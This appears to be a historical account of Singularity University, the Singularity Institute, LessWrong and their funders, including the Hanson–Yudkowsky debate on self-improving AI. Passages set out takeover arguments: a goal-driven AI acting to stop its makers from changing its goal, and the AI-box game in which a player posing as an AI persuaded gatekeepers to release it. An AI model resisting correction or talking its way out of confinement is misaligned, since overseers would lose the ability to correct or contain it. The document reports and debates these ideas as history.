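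Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the school hoped to enrol 120 students in its second summer. It took 80 and extended the programme to ten weeks. Ismail wrote that students would begin with home energy, clean water, food production and consumer waste, then spend half the programme on technology and half on projects. By 2011, there were 2,400 applicants for 80 places. A visiting speaker in 2009 wrote on the blog Gondwanaland that the students' questions suggested the programme was more mainstream than its name implied.

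### What executives heard

The first executive course ran for nine days in November 2009, with about 30 participants. The next one, in February and March 2010, cost $15,000, including food, lodging and field trips. A three-day course in Los Angeles in 2012 cost $5,000. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University* describes a $12,000 course with about 80 participants, including computer hackers, Defense Department officials and executives from Fortune 500 companies. The Daily Beast attended a later week-long course for which 98 executives from 44 countries paid $14,000 each.

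AI and robotics together made up one of six fields in the first course, according to KurzweilAI's *Singularity University Kicks Off First Executive Program* (2009). The others were nanotechnology, biotechnology, medicine and human–machine interfaces, computing and networks, and energy and the environment. A participant's diary, My Singularity's *SU Exec Program day 2* (2009), gives the timetable:

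| Part of the course | Activity |
|---|---|
| Opening evening | Keynote by Kurzweil |
| Three days | Lectures on each technology |
| Three days | Visits to Silicon Valley companies |
| Two days | Workshops on particular industries |
| Final day | Wrap-up |

Kurzweil spoke on the Friday evening and showed graph after graph for half an hour. He told the executives that thirty linear steps make thirty, while thirty doublings make a billion. Some resisted, asking about terrorists who could engineer viruses, about politics and economics, and about whether capital grows exponentially too. Kurzweil replied that such worries came from linear thinking and that problems stimulate technical solutions. The diarist was not entirely convinced. The question about capital was a good one because Kurzweil's own model relies on exponential growth in spending.

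On Saturday, breakfast was at 7.30 and classes began an hour later. Lectures on AI, robotics, networks, computing and quantum computing ran until dinner. Graduates of the summer programme presented their projects over lunch, and a social exercise lasted until 10.30 at night. AI was one of five subjects on one of the three lecture days, although it may also have come up during the company visits and workshops.

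Merkle opened Sunday with a lecture on nanotechnology that lasted about 90 minutes. He first surveyed what machines built atom by atom might do. One proposed device would carry oxygen in the blood so that a person could hold their breath for an hour. A proposed spacecraft, made of materials that existed only in theory, could take four passengers into orbit for a few thousand dollars. He then discussed the physics of very small machines and described nine molecular tools for building diamond. He said the task was hard "but it ought to work".

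The investment writer John Mauldin took the next course with 44 other participants. In *Welcome To The Future*, Mauldin (2010) called progress in AI the course's "positive surprise". His newsletter's headings, reproduced in Stockopedia's *The Singularity and our Future*, also cover nanotechnology, water, biotechnology and do-it-yourself biology. Terdiman (2010), in *At Singularity University, blowing minds and taking meetings*, reports that Rob Nail, an entrepreneur on the same course, talked to Diamandis over dinner about printing buildings on farmland he was thinking of buying. Nail later became the school's chief executive.

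The Los Angeles course took place at Fox Studios. Kurzweil appeared as a hologram to open it. At 9.30 am, Diamandis told about 50 participants to choose one of humanity's "grand challenges" and find a solution that could help a billion people. Before lunch, they heard the geneticist Craig Venter on making fuel from algae, Andrew Hessel on treating genetic code as a programming language, and Cerf on household devices that communicate with one another. At the table assigned to food, Mike Federle, the chief operating officer of Forbes, suggested artificial meat. Robert Hariri, a biotechnology entrepreneur, replied that they could make a steak immediately, but it would cost $20,000.

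### How much concerned self-improving AI

Lecturers predicted that machines would match people. In Los Angeles, Diamandis asked for forecasts for the next five to twenty years, and Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that AI's abilities would become indistinguishable from those of humans. He expected most jobs to disappear. Kurzweil pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and said that the singularity was less than 20 years away. When the Mail & Guardian reporter asked him later, Thrun disagreed that it would be a single event and described it as a continuum already well under way.

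AI had become more prominent by the time of the course that The Daily Beast attended. Diamandis told the executives that AI would soon dominate medicine, law, finance, academia and engineering, and that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero". He also expected AI to invent new drugs, which would be research by AI but not research on AI itself.

The Daily Beast explained the feedback loop to its readers and reported that Kurzweil and Diamandis took the risk of catastrophe seriously but expected a good outcome. Over two days, its reporter attended sessions on cryptocurrencies, AI, robotics, 3D printing, health care and nanotechnology. None of the accounts describes a lecture on recursive self-improvement, but the journalists and keen participants who wrote them may have left out a technical talk to make room for a robot or a celebrity.

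The warnings also concerned more familiar dangers. In Los Angeles, Barry showed films of military robots and said he could see no point at which armies would stop making them more autonomous. Venter worried that amateurs would be able to make the Ebola virus, which has a very small genome.

### Why executives paid for it

Many executives wanted to find out what might disrupt their industries. "CEOs are desperate to know this stuff," Federle told the Mail & Guardian. Simon Levene, a technology investor, said he had paid $5,000 for the three days because no other course covered so many disciplines and he could hardly keep up with the changes himself. He thought he had probably already learned more at Fox Studios than during his Harvard MBA. He was also one of the more critical participants, complaining that the speakers glossed over ethical and regulatory problems. He wanted international oversight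 because he didn't trust markets or governments to provide it.

A Singularity University testimonial page quotes executives with narrower aims. Jack Sim, founder of the social enterprise BOP Hub, wanted to use technology to help the four billion people living on less than eight dollars a day start businesses and find jobs. Ernesto Rodriguez Leal, head of innovation at the Mexican water company Grupo Rotoplas, valued a business-model workshop that helped him plan for a product's regulation and approval. These testimonials are poor evidence that the school's courses work, but they show which benefits it thought would attract customers.

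Executives also valued the contacts they made. Richards quoted a participant in the first course who had gained "amazing, amazing contacts" and expected to use what they had learned to shape their company's near-term strategy. In Los Angeles, an executive could meet the second-richest man in Mexico, the head of the Pentagon's research agency and the astronaut Buzz Aldrin. Jim Gianopulos, the chairman of Fox Filmed Entertainment, had taken an earlier course and become an enthusiastic advocate.

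None of these people cited an intelligence explosion as their reason for attending. The closest thing was a popular question, after Diamandis's lecture to the 98 executives, about how humans could stay relevant in the economy of the future. Diamandis advised them to bring in half a dozen 23-year-olds, who would be less attached to old ways of working.

### Exponential organisations

Ismail turned this sort of advice into a management doctrine in *Exponential Organizations* (2014), written with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They define an exponential organisation as one whose output or impact is at least ten times that of its peers because it uses new ways of organising that exploit accelerating technologies. It begins with a very ambitious aim, which they call a "massive transformative purpose". It owns little and has few permanent employees. It hires staff on demand, draws on a large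 community of users, borrows or rents equipment and uses algorithms for routine decisions. Its small teams have a lot of autonomy, track their results in real time and experiment constantly.

Getaround, which rents out other people's cars, illustrates the reasoning. A conventional rental company that wants another 1,000 cars at $20,000 each has to raise $20 million, so it can grow only as fast as it raises money. Getaround needs only to persuade 1,000 owners to join, and its software can handle the extra bookings at little cost. It might therefore keep doubling for several years.

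Executives could apply some of what the program taught as soon as they got home. The artrprnr blog post *Ten Lessons Learned from Singularity University's Executive Program* reproduces a list by a participant, Eddie Ng. Ng first advises companies to fail quickly and often, and to record what they learn so that others can use it. Ng also recommends designing for rapid experiments.

The doctrine is hard to test because exponential organisations are defined partly by their success. A list of them leaves out every company that used the same methods and failed, so it can't show how often the methods work. Car sharing also depends on insurance, parking and the behaviour of strangers, and none of these improves by regular doubling. AI is a tool for running a business in this doctrine, and a manager could adopt all of it without believing that AI will ever match people.

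### From nonprofit to company

Executive teaching brought in far more money than the summer programme. If the 2009 scholarships covered the whole fee, about 16 students paid a total of $400,000. The 98 executives at the later one-week course paid almost $1.4 million, nearly as much as the $1.5 million a year that Google eventually gave the school.

The school started as a nonprofit and began converting to a for-profit business in 2012. That year it also bought the Singularity Summit and a technology news site, Singularity Hub. In 2013, its owners incorporated Singularity Education Group as a California benefit corporation, a type of company that can distribute profits but whose directors must also consider the public good. The company kept Singularity University as its trading name.

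Google ended its annual grant in 2017. The school also postponed the summer programme, by then named the Global Solutions Program, and laid off 14 people. In February 2018, it announced a $32 million investment led by Boeing and the investment firm WestRiver Group.

About a week later, Bloomberg Businessweek linked the layoffs to the loss of Google's money. Nail (2018) disputed this in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, writing that the school had decided to redesign the summer programme months before Google acted, which left the staff who supported it without work. He said Google reduced its funding for the programme because it had been postponed, continued to support another of the school's startup initiatives and was open to reconsidering when the programme returned. Both accounts have the school losing money for the summer programme and cutting staff, and they differ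 mainly about the cause.

The magazine also reported complaints of discrimination, and allegations that a teacher had sexually harassed a student and that an executive had been involved in a theft. Nail replied that many of the accusations concerned the earlier nonprofit and people who no longer worked at the school. He wrote that the company did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. He did not answer the individual allegations in detail.

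In 2019, the company bought the technology news site Futurism and moved from the NASA research park to Santa Clara. It also added franchises in Brazil and Australia, where local partners ran events under its name. Nail left as chief executive that year. The company sold Futurism in 2021.

Diamandis founded a more exclusive programme, Abundance 360, in 2013. It brought together invited entrepreneurs and investors interested in exponential technology and longer lives, and it later became part of Singularity University. In early 2021, it held a mostly maskless meeting in Santa Monica, California, despite a local stay-at-home order. MIT Technology Review reported that the meeting caused a COVID-19 outbreak among those present.

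The summits have outlasted the original campus. Singularity held one in Madrid in November 2024, and organisers in South Africa, Brazil and India held events in 2024 and 2025. The Indian meeting drew 120 students of engineering, business and computing. As of late 2026, the company's website lists a five-day executive course, programmes designed for individual companies and a three-day programme on biotechnology. The teachers in Singularity University's *The Singularity Exponential* include Hod Lipson, who works on AI and robotics at Columbia University, and the biologist Tiffany Vora. The website still carries Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of change in a century.

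## The Singularity Institute and its online forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he drew up a plan for winning over the technology industry, eight years before Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University. He wanted to bring about the singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for it. The plan led to the Singularity Institute. By the end of 2002, however, he had decided that the AI he had meant to build would have killed everyone.

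Unlike Singularity University, the institute gave its ideas away, on e-mail lists and blogs, then asked readers for help and donations.

### The hurry to build AI

At seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) sent the Extropians' e-mail list a message, *Sites*, advertising two essays on his website. One explained why people could not hope to understand beings smarter than themselves. It offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

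Yudkowsky later started a separate mailing list, SL4 (Shock Level Four), for the most startling ideas. The memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes him arguing that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. Members discussed all kinds of future technology, but above all whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default.

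A month earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) had written that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that only an intelligence greater than a human's could reliably prevent this. He therefore set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for creating a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself.

He did not think one team could write such a program. Volunteers would develop the core as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and companies would build an industry on top of it. He had a modest product in mind, AI that would help programmers find mistakes and make software cheaper to write. He argued that a human programmer is like a blind painter, because people have no part of the brain specialised for code. Companies competing to sell better tools would also pay for research he needed.

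Yudkowsky planned different publicity for different audiences. He wanted to tell internet tycoons and programmers everything. Ideally, he would have "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", chief executives who liked the idea of using AI, and politicians who took no interest. If legislation obstructed the project, it could move to Australia or even China. He expected most of the money to come from a few wealthy people, because even charities that canvass the public typically get 80 per cent of their funds from large donors. He therefore intended from the start that the institute would depend on technology investors, as it later did.

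Yudkowsky and his two backers founded the institute on 27 July 2000. Its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September, Yudkowsky had declared much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team could write the seed AI without open-source volunteers or a whole industry. The institute began developing a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

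### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 1997, Yudkowsky believed he could prove that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He restated the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* in order to reject it. He had argued that if life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot count against building a superintelligence. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, even the risk that the machine might wipe out humanity was no objection, because either that outcome would be right or nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

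Part of this works. Let *p* be the probability that nothing matters. If nothing matters, building and not building are equally good, so the difference in expected value is (1 − *p*) × (the value of building minus the value of not building, if something does matter). As long as *p* is less than 1, it doesn't affect which option has the higher expected value.

His mistake was to assume that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. He later said he had treated "should" as something that would compel any mind that worked it out. But a machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no inclination to follow it.

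He kept to the plan for a time after he noticed the problem. In June 2001, the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a long design document on how to keep a self-improving machine's goals good for humanity. But in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an essay from September 2008, he writes that in 2001 he was admitting that his old view was less and less likely to be true while finding new reasons for the same plan.

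Yudkowsky broke with his earlier views in late 2002. He had begun to think of intelligence as optimisation, the steering of events towards some target, and that target need not be one people would like. He concluded that his 1997 proposals, so far as they were coherent at all, would have been fatal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that until then he had never really believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had weighed the risk of a fundamental mistake in his arguments, and even defended taking it, without imagining that such a mistake could happen. He resolved not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

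These accounts are recollections from about six years later, and Yudkowsky warned that he didn't trust his memory and found his early writing too painful to reread. The surviving documents support the general direction of the change but suggest it was slower, since the institute's stated purpose included the word "Friendly" well before late 2002. One reader found a message dated 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would also like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, if anyone would provide at least $100 million a year.

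Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the new rule in the comments. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so people who waited for it would be unlikely to build AGI first. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless the outcome is good. Yudkowsky had said in the essay that he once used the argument about rivals. He thought developers could vividly imagine losing a race, but not that they might kill everybody.

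Both sides had a point. A careful project that finishes second protects people only if the winner adopts its work, but a project that hurries because its rivals do gives them more reason to hurry.

### The argument in its mature form

The later aim of the institute, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. The argument for doing so has four steps:

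1. An AI could improve its own intelligence.
2. The improvement could be fast.
3. A very capable AI need not share human goals.
4. People must therefore get its goals right before it becomes powerful.

The case for self-improvement starts from the fact that an AI is software, so one that is good at programming could work on itself. In 2000, Yudkowsky's best example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had come up with new ideas in areas from game-playing to chip design. Eurisko is evidence that a program can contribute to discoveries, but it is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion because it did not set off a runaway process.

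The AI would improve quickly only if it got better at research faster than the research got harder, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. The argument requires only that an AI go from below human ability to far above it before anyone could react.

The economist Caplan (2016) reproduces Yudkowsky's statement of why a capable AI might be hostile to human interests. The "orthogonality thesis" is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not make an AI kind. "Instrumental convergence" means that AIs with very different goals would need the same resources. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but leaving them alive would mean giving up atoms it could use. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice", but finds the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to be sure whether he accepts it.

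On this view, the goals have to be right in advance because people would not get a second attempt. An AI with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to stop its makers from changing that goal. Yudkowsky also thought that only a tiny share of possible goals would lead to good outcomes. One of his readers imagined an arithmetic error that raised the value a supposedly Friendly AI placed on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, and concluded that its programmers would need something close to mathematical proof.

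A natural reply is to keep the AI confined. Yudkowsky tested this in March 2002 with a game in which he played the AI and Nathan Russell played a gatekeeper who could release it. Russell let the AI out, as did David McFadzean that July and Carl Shulman in 2005. Three players with nothing real to lose are a small and unusual sample, but the argument concerns an AI far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

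His positive proposal, published in 2004, was "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. The proposal described the AI's goal but was not a program anyone could run.

The argument for setting an AI's goals beforehand depends heavily on the assumption that AI will improve quickly. If AIs improve gradually, and many organisations have them, people can notice bad behaviour in a weak system and correct it before they build a strong one. Robin Hanson disputed that assumption but accepted much of the rest of the argument.

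### The debate with Robin Hanson

Thousands of people read Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose writer was one of those readers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book of more than 700 pages that collects the posts and later material. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI very rapidly improving its own abilities.

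Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists evaluating UberTool, an invented company that planned to develop tools that improve one another. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

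Hanson's best evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart came closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had the right idea years before its competitors, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

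How far one team can get ahead depends partly on whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. If a product depends on 10,000 small improvements, and each team has an even chance of finding any one of them, most teams will find between 4,900 and 5,100, so none can get far ahead. If the product depends on a single great insight, half the teams will find it and the rest will have nothing. Copying narrows the gaps further. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry spread much more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, which he attributed mainly to leaks of information between competitors.

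The calculation assumes that finding one improvement does not help a team find the next. Yudkowsky thought this would not hold for a self-improving AI. He called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself. The computer mouse helped Engelbart's engineers edit documents but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that found a better way to think would use it to look for the next one.

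Yudkowsky's own precedent was the human brain, which evolved from our ancestors' brains over a period that is very short by evolutionary standards. Humans then took over the planet and chimpanzees did not, so a modest change in design had apparently produced an enormous difference in power. He thought farming, one of Hanson's examples, "sets too low a standard" for comparison.

Neither man persuaded the other. The book's conclusion includes Hanson's post "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why". They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

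By then the disagreement was narrower than it looked. In a passage quoted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an article on a critical wiki, Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that they may greatly increase economic growth. He does not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from losing to a single human to taking over the world, and he calls that degree of unevenness "implausibly extreme".

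Other critics agreed with Hanson on this point. Caplan wrote in a post for Econlib that a superintelligence would arrive in a gradual, decentralised way, if at all, though he was surprised that Hanson took the possibility so seriously. Many years later, the researcher Richard Ngo argued in *3rd discussion*, notes on a conversation with Yudkowsky, that recursive self-improvement is a powerful abstraction that gets much messier in the real world. He therefore expected an intermediate period in which people could learn and prepare.

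Hanson had more relevant historical evidence, but by his own count at most three bursts of mutually improving tools have ever substantially changed the world's growth rate, and none involved a tool that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky offered a mechanism and a striking example from biology, but no example of software that had done what he described.

### Essays, comments and recruits

Yudkowsky wrote his essays partly to recruit. He had often been exasperated by people on SL4 who he thought could not reason properly. The memoirist remembers being so bad at a basic exercise in probability that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told the list that the institute needed good programmers and he planned to write a book on rationality to attract them. He then went largely quiet to work on AI safety, according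 to LessWrong's own history. When he made less progress than he wanted, he decided to train people who might help.

Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006, became known as the Sequences. They covered probability, common errors of reasoning, evolution, quantum physics and ethics before reaching AI, so a reader who finished them had learned a vocabulary and a way of arguing as well as a conclusion about AI. On LessWrong, which opened with these posts in February 2009, anyone could write, and members voted on what they read. Members later reposted the old essays in order, each with a short summary and a new discussion, as in *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*. Yudkowsky also wrote a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality.

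The comments could be harsh. Under the essay on his "folly", one reader asked how much his past failures had reduced his confidence in his current ideas. This was a fair question, since he taught Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Another reader called the whole approach "batty as hell" and thought it absurd that someone could solve the problem just by thinking very hard and then write the program. Such criticism exposed weak arguments, but it could not replace experiments, which were impossible because no self-improving AI existed.

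Some participants later worked for the institute. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, became its advocacy director in 2004. Carl Shulman played the gatekeeper in 2005, wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate and, as a visiting fellow, helped write the institute's paper on catastrophic risk. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The memoirist later moved to Berkeley, lived in Anissimov's group house and met other readers at weekend parties.

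The surviving figures describe a small but committed public and a growing budget:

| Period | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2005 to Feb. 2006 | Donations matched in the institute's fundraising drive | up to $100,000 |
| At its peak | LessWrong page views per day | over 15,000 |
| 2016 | Responses to the LessWrong survey | over 3,000 |
| 2016 | Grant from Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Grant from Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
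| 2020 | Grant from Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.7 million |
| 2023 | Responses to the LessWrong survey | 558 |

The investor Peter Thiel led the first drive, and Open Philanthropy is a large grant-maker. The financial figures come from the *Timeline* and the page views from LessWrong. The survey numbers are less reliable because they come from Longterm Wiki, an online compilation.

At five pages per visitor, 15,000 page views would mean about 3,000 visitors a day. That is a small number for a website, but a large one for an audience that had read hundreds of essays on probability. The survey is a poor guide to activity on the site. By LessWrong's own account, the site was busiest in 2011–13 and quietest in 2016–17, yet the survey drew its largest response in 2016. Many former members had by then moved to their own blogs or to meetings in person, and probably still answered the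 survey.

It is harder to establish whether the essays made people better at reasoning. The memoirist volunteered for a study of the Center for Applied Rationality, which grew out of the community and ran workshops, but was placed in the control group. In Berkeley, the memoirist was surprised by how bad many self-described rationalists were at rationality. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that the essays gave people a shared language more than they changed how people behaved.

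### Researchers study the community

By the 2020s, the forums were part of a much larger network of charities, research groups and companies. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how this network produces and spreads its ideas, covering web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, said on Overthink's *Episode 101* that the research began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then giving large sums to the field.

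They found that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to human survival, had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of deciding what is true. Recruiting and research reinforced each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and then read safety research on the same forums that had led to the job. Members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas kept reaching people outside the community.

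Ahmed has said in interviews that most people who joined came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. Some outsiders came mainly for the money. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors had taken grants to free themselves from teaching without looking into the ideas behind the grants. Other people told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

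The study's hypothetical student closely resembles the LessWrong readers of a decade earlier, but the researchers began work in 2022, when far more money was available. Because they started from one foundation's grants, they probably saw more of the well-funded organisations than of the hobbyists. They describe how beliefs spread, and a belief that spreads among friends can still be true.

Later writers have mostly debated the drawbacks of this closeness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that, by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the Ahmed study an ethnography and uses it to warn about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation. The paper proposes a code under which researchers would publish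 their materials, document their claims and let outsiders check them.

In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. She worries that readers will mistake their views for expert consensus.

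## The investors and the Singularity Summit

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky assumed that a few rich people in Silicon Valley would pay for most of the work on self-improving AI. The best known of those who did pay are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. Both gave money to the Singularity Institute and spoke at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Both also invested in DeepMind, a London company. Its founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky and later sold the company to Google.

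The two men gave similar reasons. They argued that if AI could improve itself, the result would matter more than any other economic question, and that hardly anyone was paying for work on it.

### The case in the investors' words

Thiel spoke to more than 800 people at the New York Summit in October 2009, about a year after the banking crisis. According to Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, he told them that the Singularity was the most important economic, political and technological question. He argued that banks lend because they expect borrowers to have more money later, so they are relying on a forecast of growth. For example, lenders might expect incomes to grow by about 4 per cent a year, or by half over ten years. If growth is only 1 per cent a year, incomes rise by only a tenth over that period and many borrowers default. Thiel thought that lenders had made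 this kind of mistake, and he called the result a technology crisis rather than a housing crisis.

On this reasoning, anyone valuing a long-term investment has to guess how fast technology will advance, and an intelligence explosion would be the largest advance. That is a good reason to study the question, but it is not evidence that an explosion will happen. Thiel worried that growth had fallen short, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress. Audiences at the Summits heard both views. In 2011, the economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk on "the Great Stagnation", his name for slow growth in rich countries, and debated the subject with Michael Vassar, the institute's president.

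Tallinn put more weight on the danger and on how few people were working on it. In a statement that MIRI published under its old name in December 2010, he wrote that humans had become the dominant species by being the most intelligent, and that machines would take that position this century. He added that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he decided the institute was worth following "across 10 time zones".

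The institute encouraged donors to consider the expected benefit per dollar. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion this century, and a gift of $100,000 raises the chance that it goes well by one in a million, the gift has a one in ten million chance of making the difference. With seven billion lives at stake, the gift would save an expected 700 lives, at about $140 each.

The result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. If the true figure is one in a billion, each life costs about $140,000. The shortage of other donors is some reason to expect a gift to go far, since the first researchers in a field can work on its easiest problems. But a field can also lack donors because nobody knows how to make progress in it.

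Holden Karnofsky pressed the institute on this point. He had co-founded GiveWell, which compares charities by what they achieve with their money. He questioned the institute's staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn about it that May and June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first call. In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong. He doubted that the institute could produce measurable results, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

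In November 2009, an intern named Amy Willey discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, which gave donors another reason for caution. The institute recovered some of the money through legal action. Willey later produced the last three Summits that the institute ran alone.

### Peter Thiel's support and disappointment

Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006, towards the end of the matching drive he led. He also helped found the Summit, which first met that May. By October 2009, he had given the institute more than $100,000, according to Myers.

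On the last afternoon of the 2009 Summit, Vassar asked Thiel, Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey when they had realised they wanted to change the world. Thiel replied that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age. A sceptical blogger for The New Atlantis recorded him saying that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". To win people over, de Grey recommended embarrassing opponents, but Thiel preferred to explain his case patiently because people might have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs.

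He also tried to recruit other donors. In December 2010, he hosted a dinner where eight organisations pitched to about 200 guests, much as founders pitch to investors.

Thiel later described the institute much less favorably. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of his talk at the Oxford Union. He recalled that around 2003 people still told a hopeful story about AI, in which it was somewhat dangerous and they would have to work hard to make it friendly. He remembered the institute as pushing for faster progress. When he got back in touch with many of its people by 2015, they no longer seemed to be in a hurry, and he thought the project had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". In his view, they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites who wanted to slow AI down.

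Thiel said that an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky had confirmed his suspicion. Yudkowsky argued in the post that humanity was not going to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and should try to die with slightly more dignity. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings quoted by Gizmodo, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

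Thiel's memory of an institute in a hurry fits its plan of 2000 better than the organisation he funded. Yudkowsky had resolved in late 2002, three years before Thiel's matching drive, not to build a self-improving AI until he knew it was safe. At the 2007 Summit, which Thiel helped to open, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Thiel's account of the change of mood is better supported. As late as 2010, the title of Yudkowsky's Summit talk included the phrase "positive futurism", whereas the 2022 post was not optimistic.

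### Jaan Tallinn's gifts

Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, and by 2010 he was giving talks on it, including one to a group of entrepreneurs in Finland. That December, he and Edwin Evans, who ran a start-up that made mobile applications, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts made to the institute within a month. MIRI announced that donors had met the target, bringing the total raised to $250,000.

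The institute relied heavily on offers of this kind. It ran another $125,000 match in the summer of 2011 and one for $115,000 at the end of 2012, funded by eight people. Small donors could see that someone with more to lose had already committed, but they could not easily tell whether the wealthy donors would have given the same amount anyway, in which case the match would not have doubled the effect of their gifts.

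Tallinn also spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits. When Vassar left the institute in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company that researched medical questions for wealthy clients, Tallinn joined the venture and Thiel invested $500,000. By then, both investors were backing people from the institute's circle as well as the institute itself.

### Seven Summits

The first Summit was a one-day meeting at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and most later ones lasted two days. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders and gives the usual audience as over 800. That figure is the guide to attendance for the years marked with a dash in the table.

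| Year | Place | Attendance | Speakers from business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | – | Peter Thiel, Ray Kurzweil |
| 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | – | Thiel, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, Peter Norvig (Google), Barney Pell (Powerset) |
| 2008 | San Jose | – | Justin Rattner (Intel), Dharmendra Modha (IBM), the investor Esther Dyson |
| 2009 | New York | over 800 | Thiel, Stephen Wolfram (Wolfram Research) |
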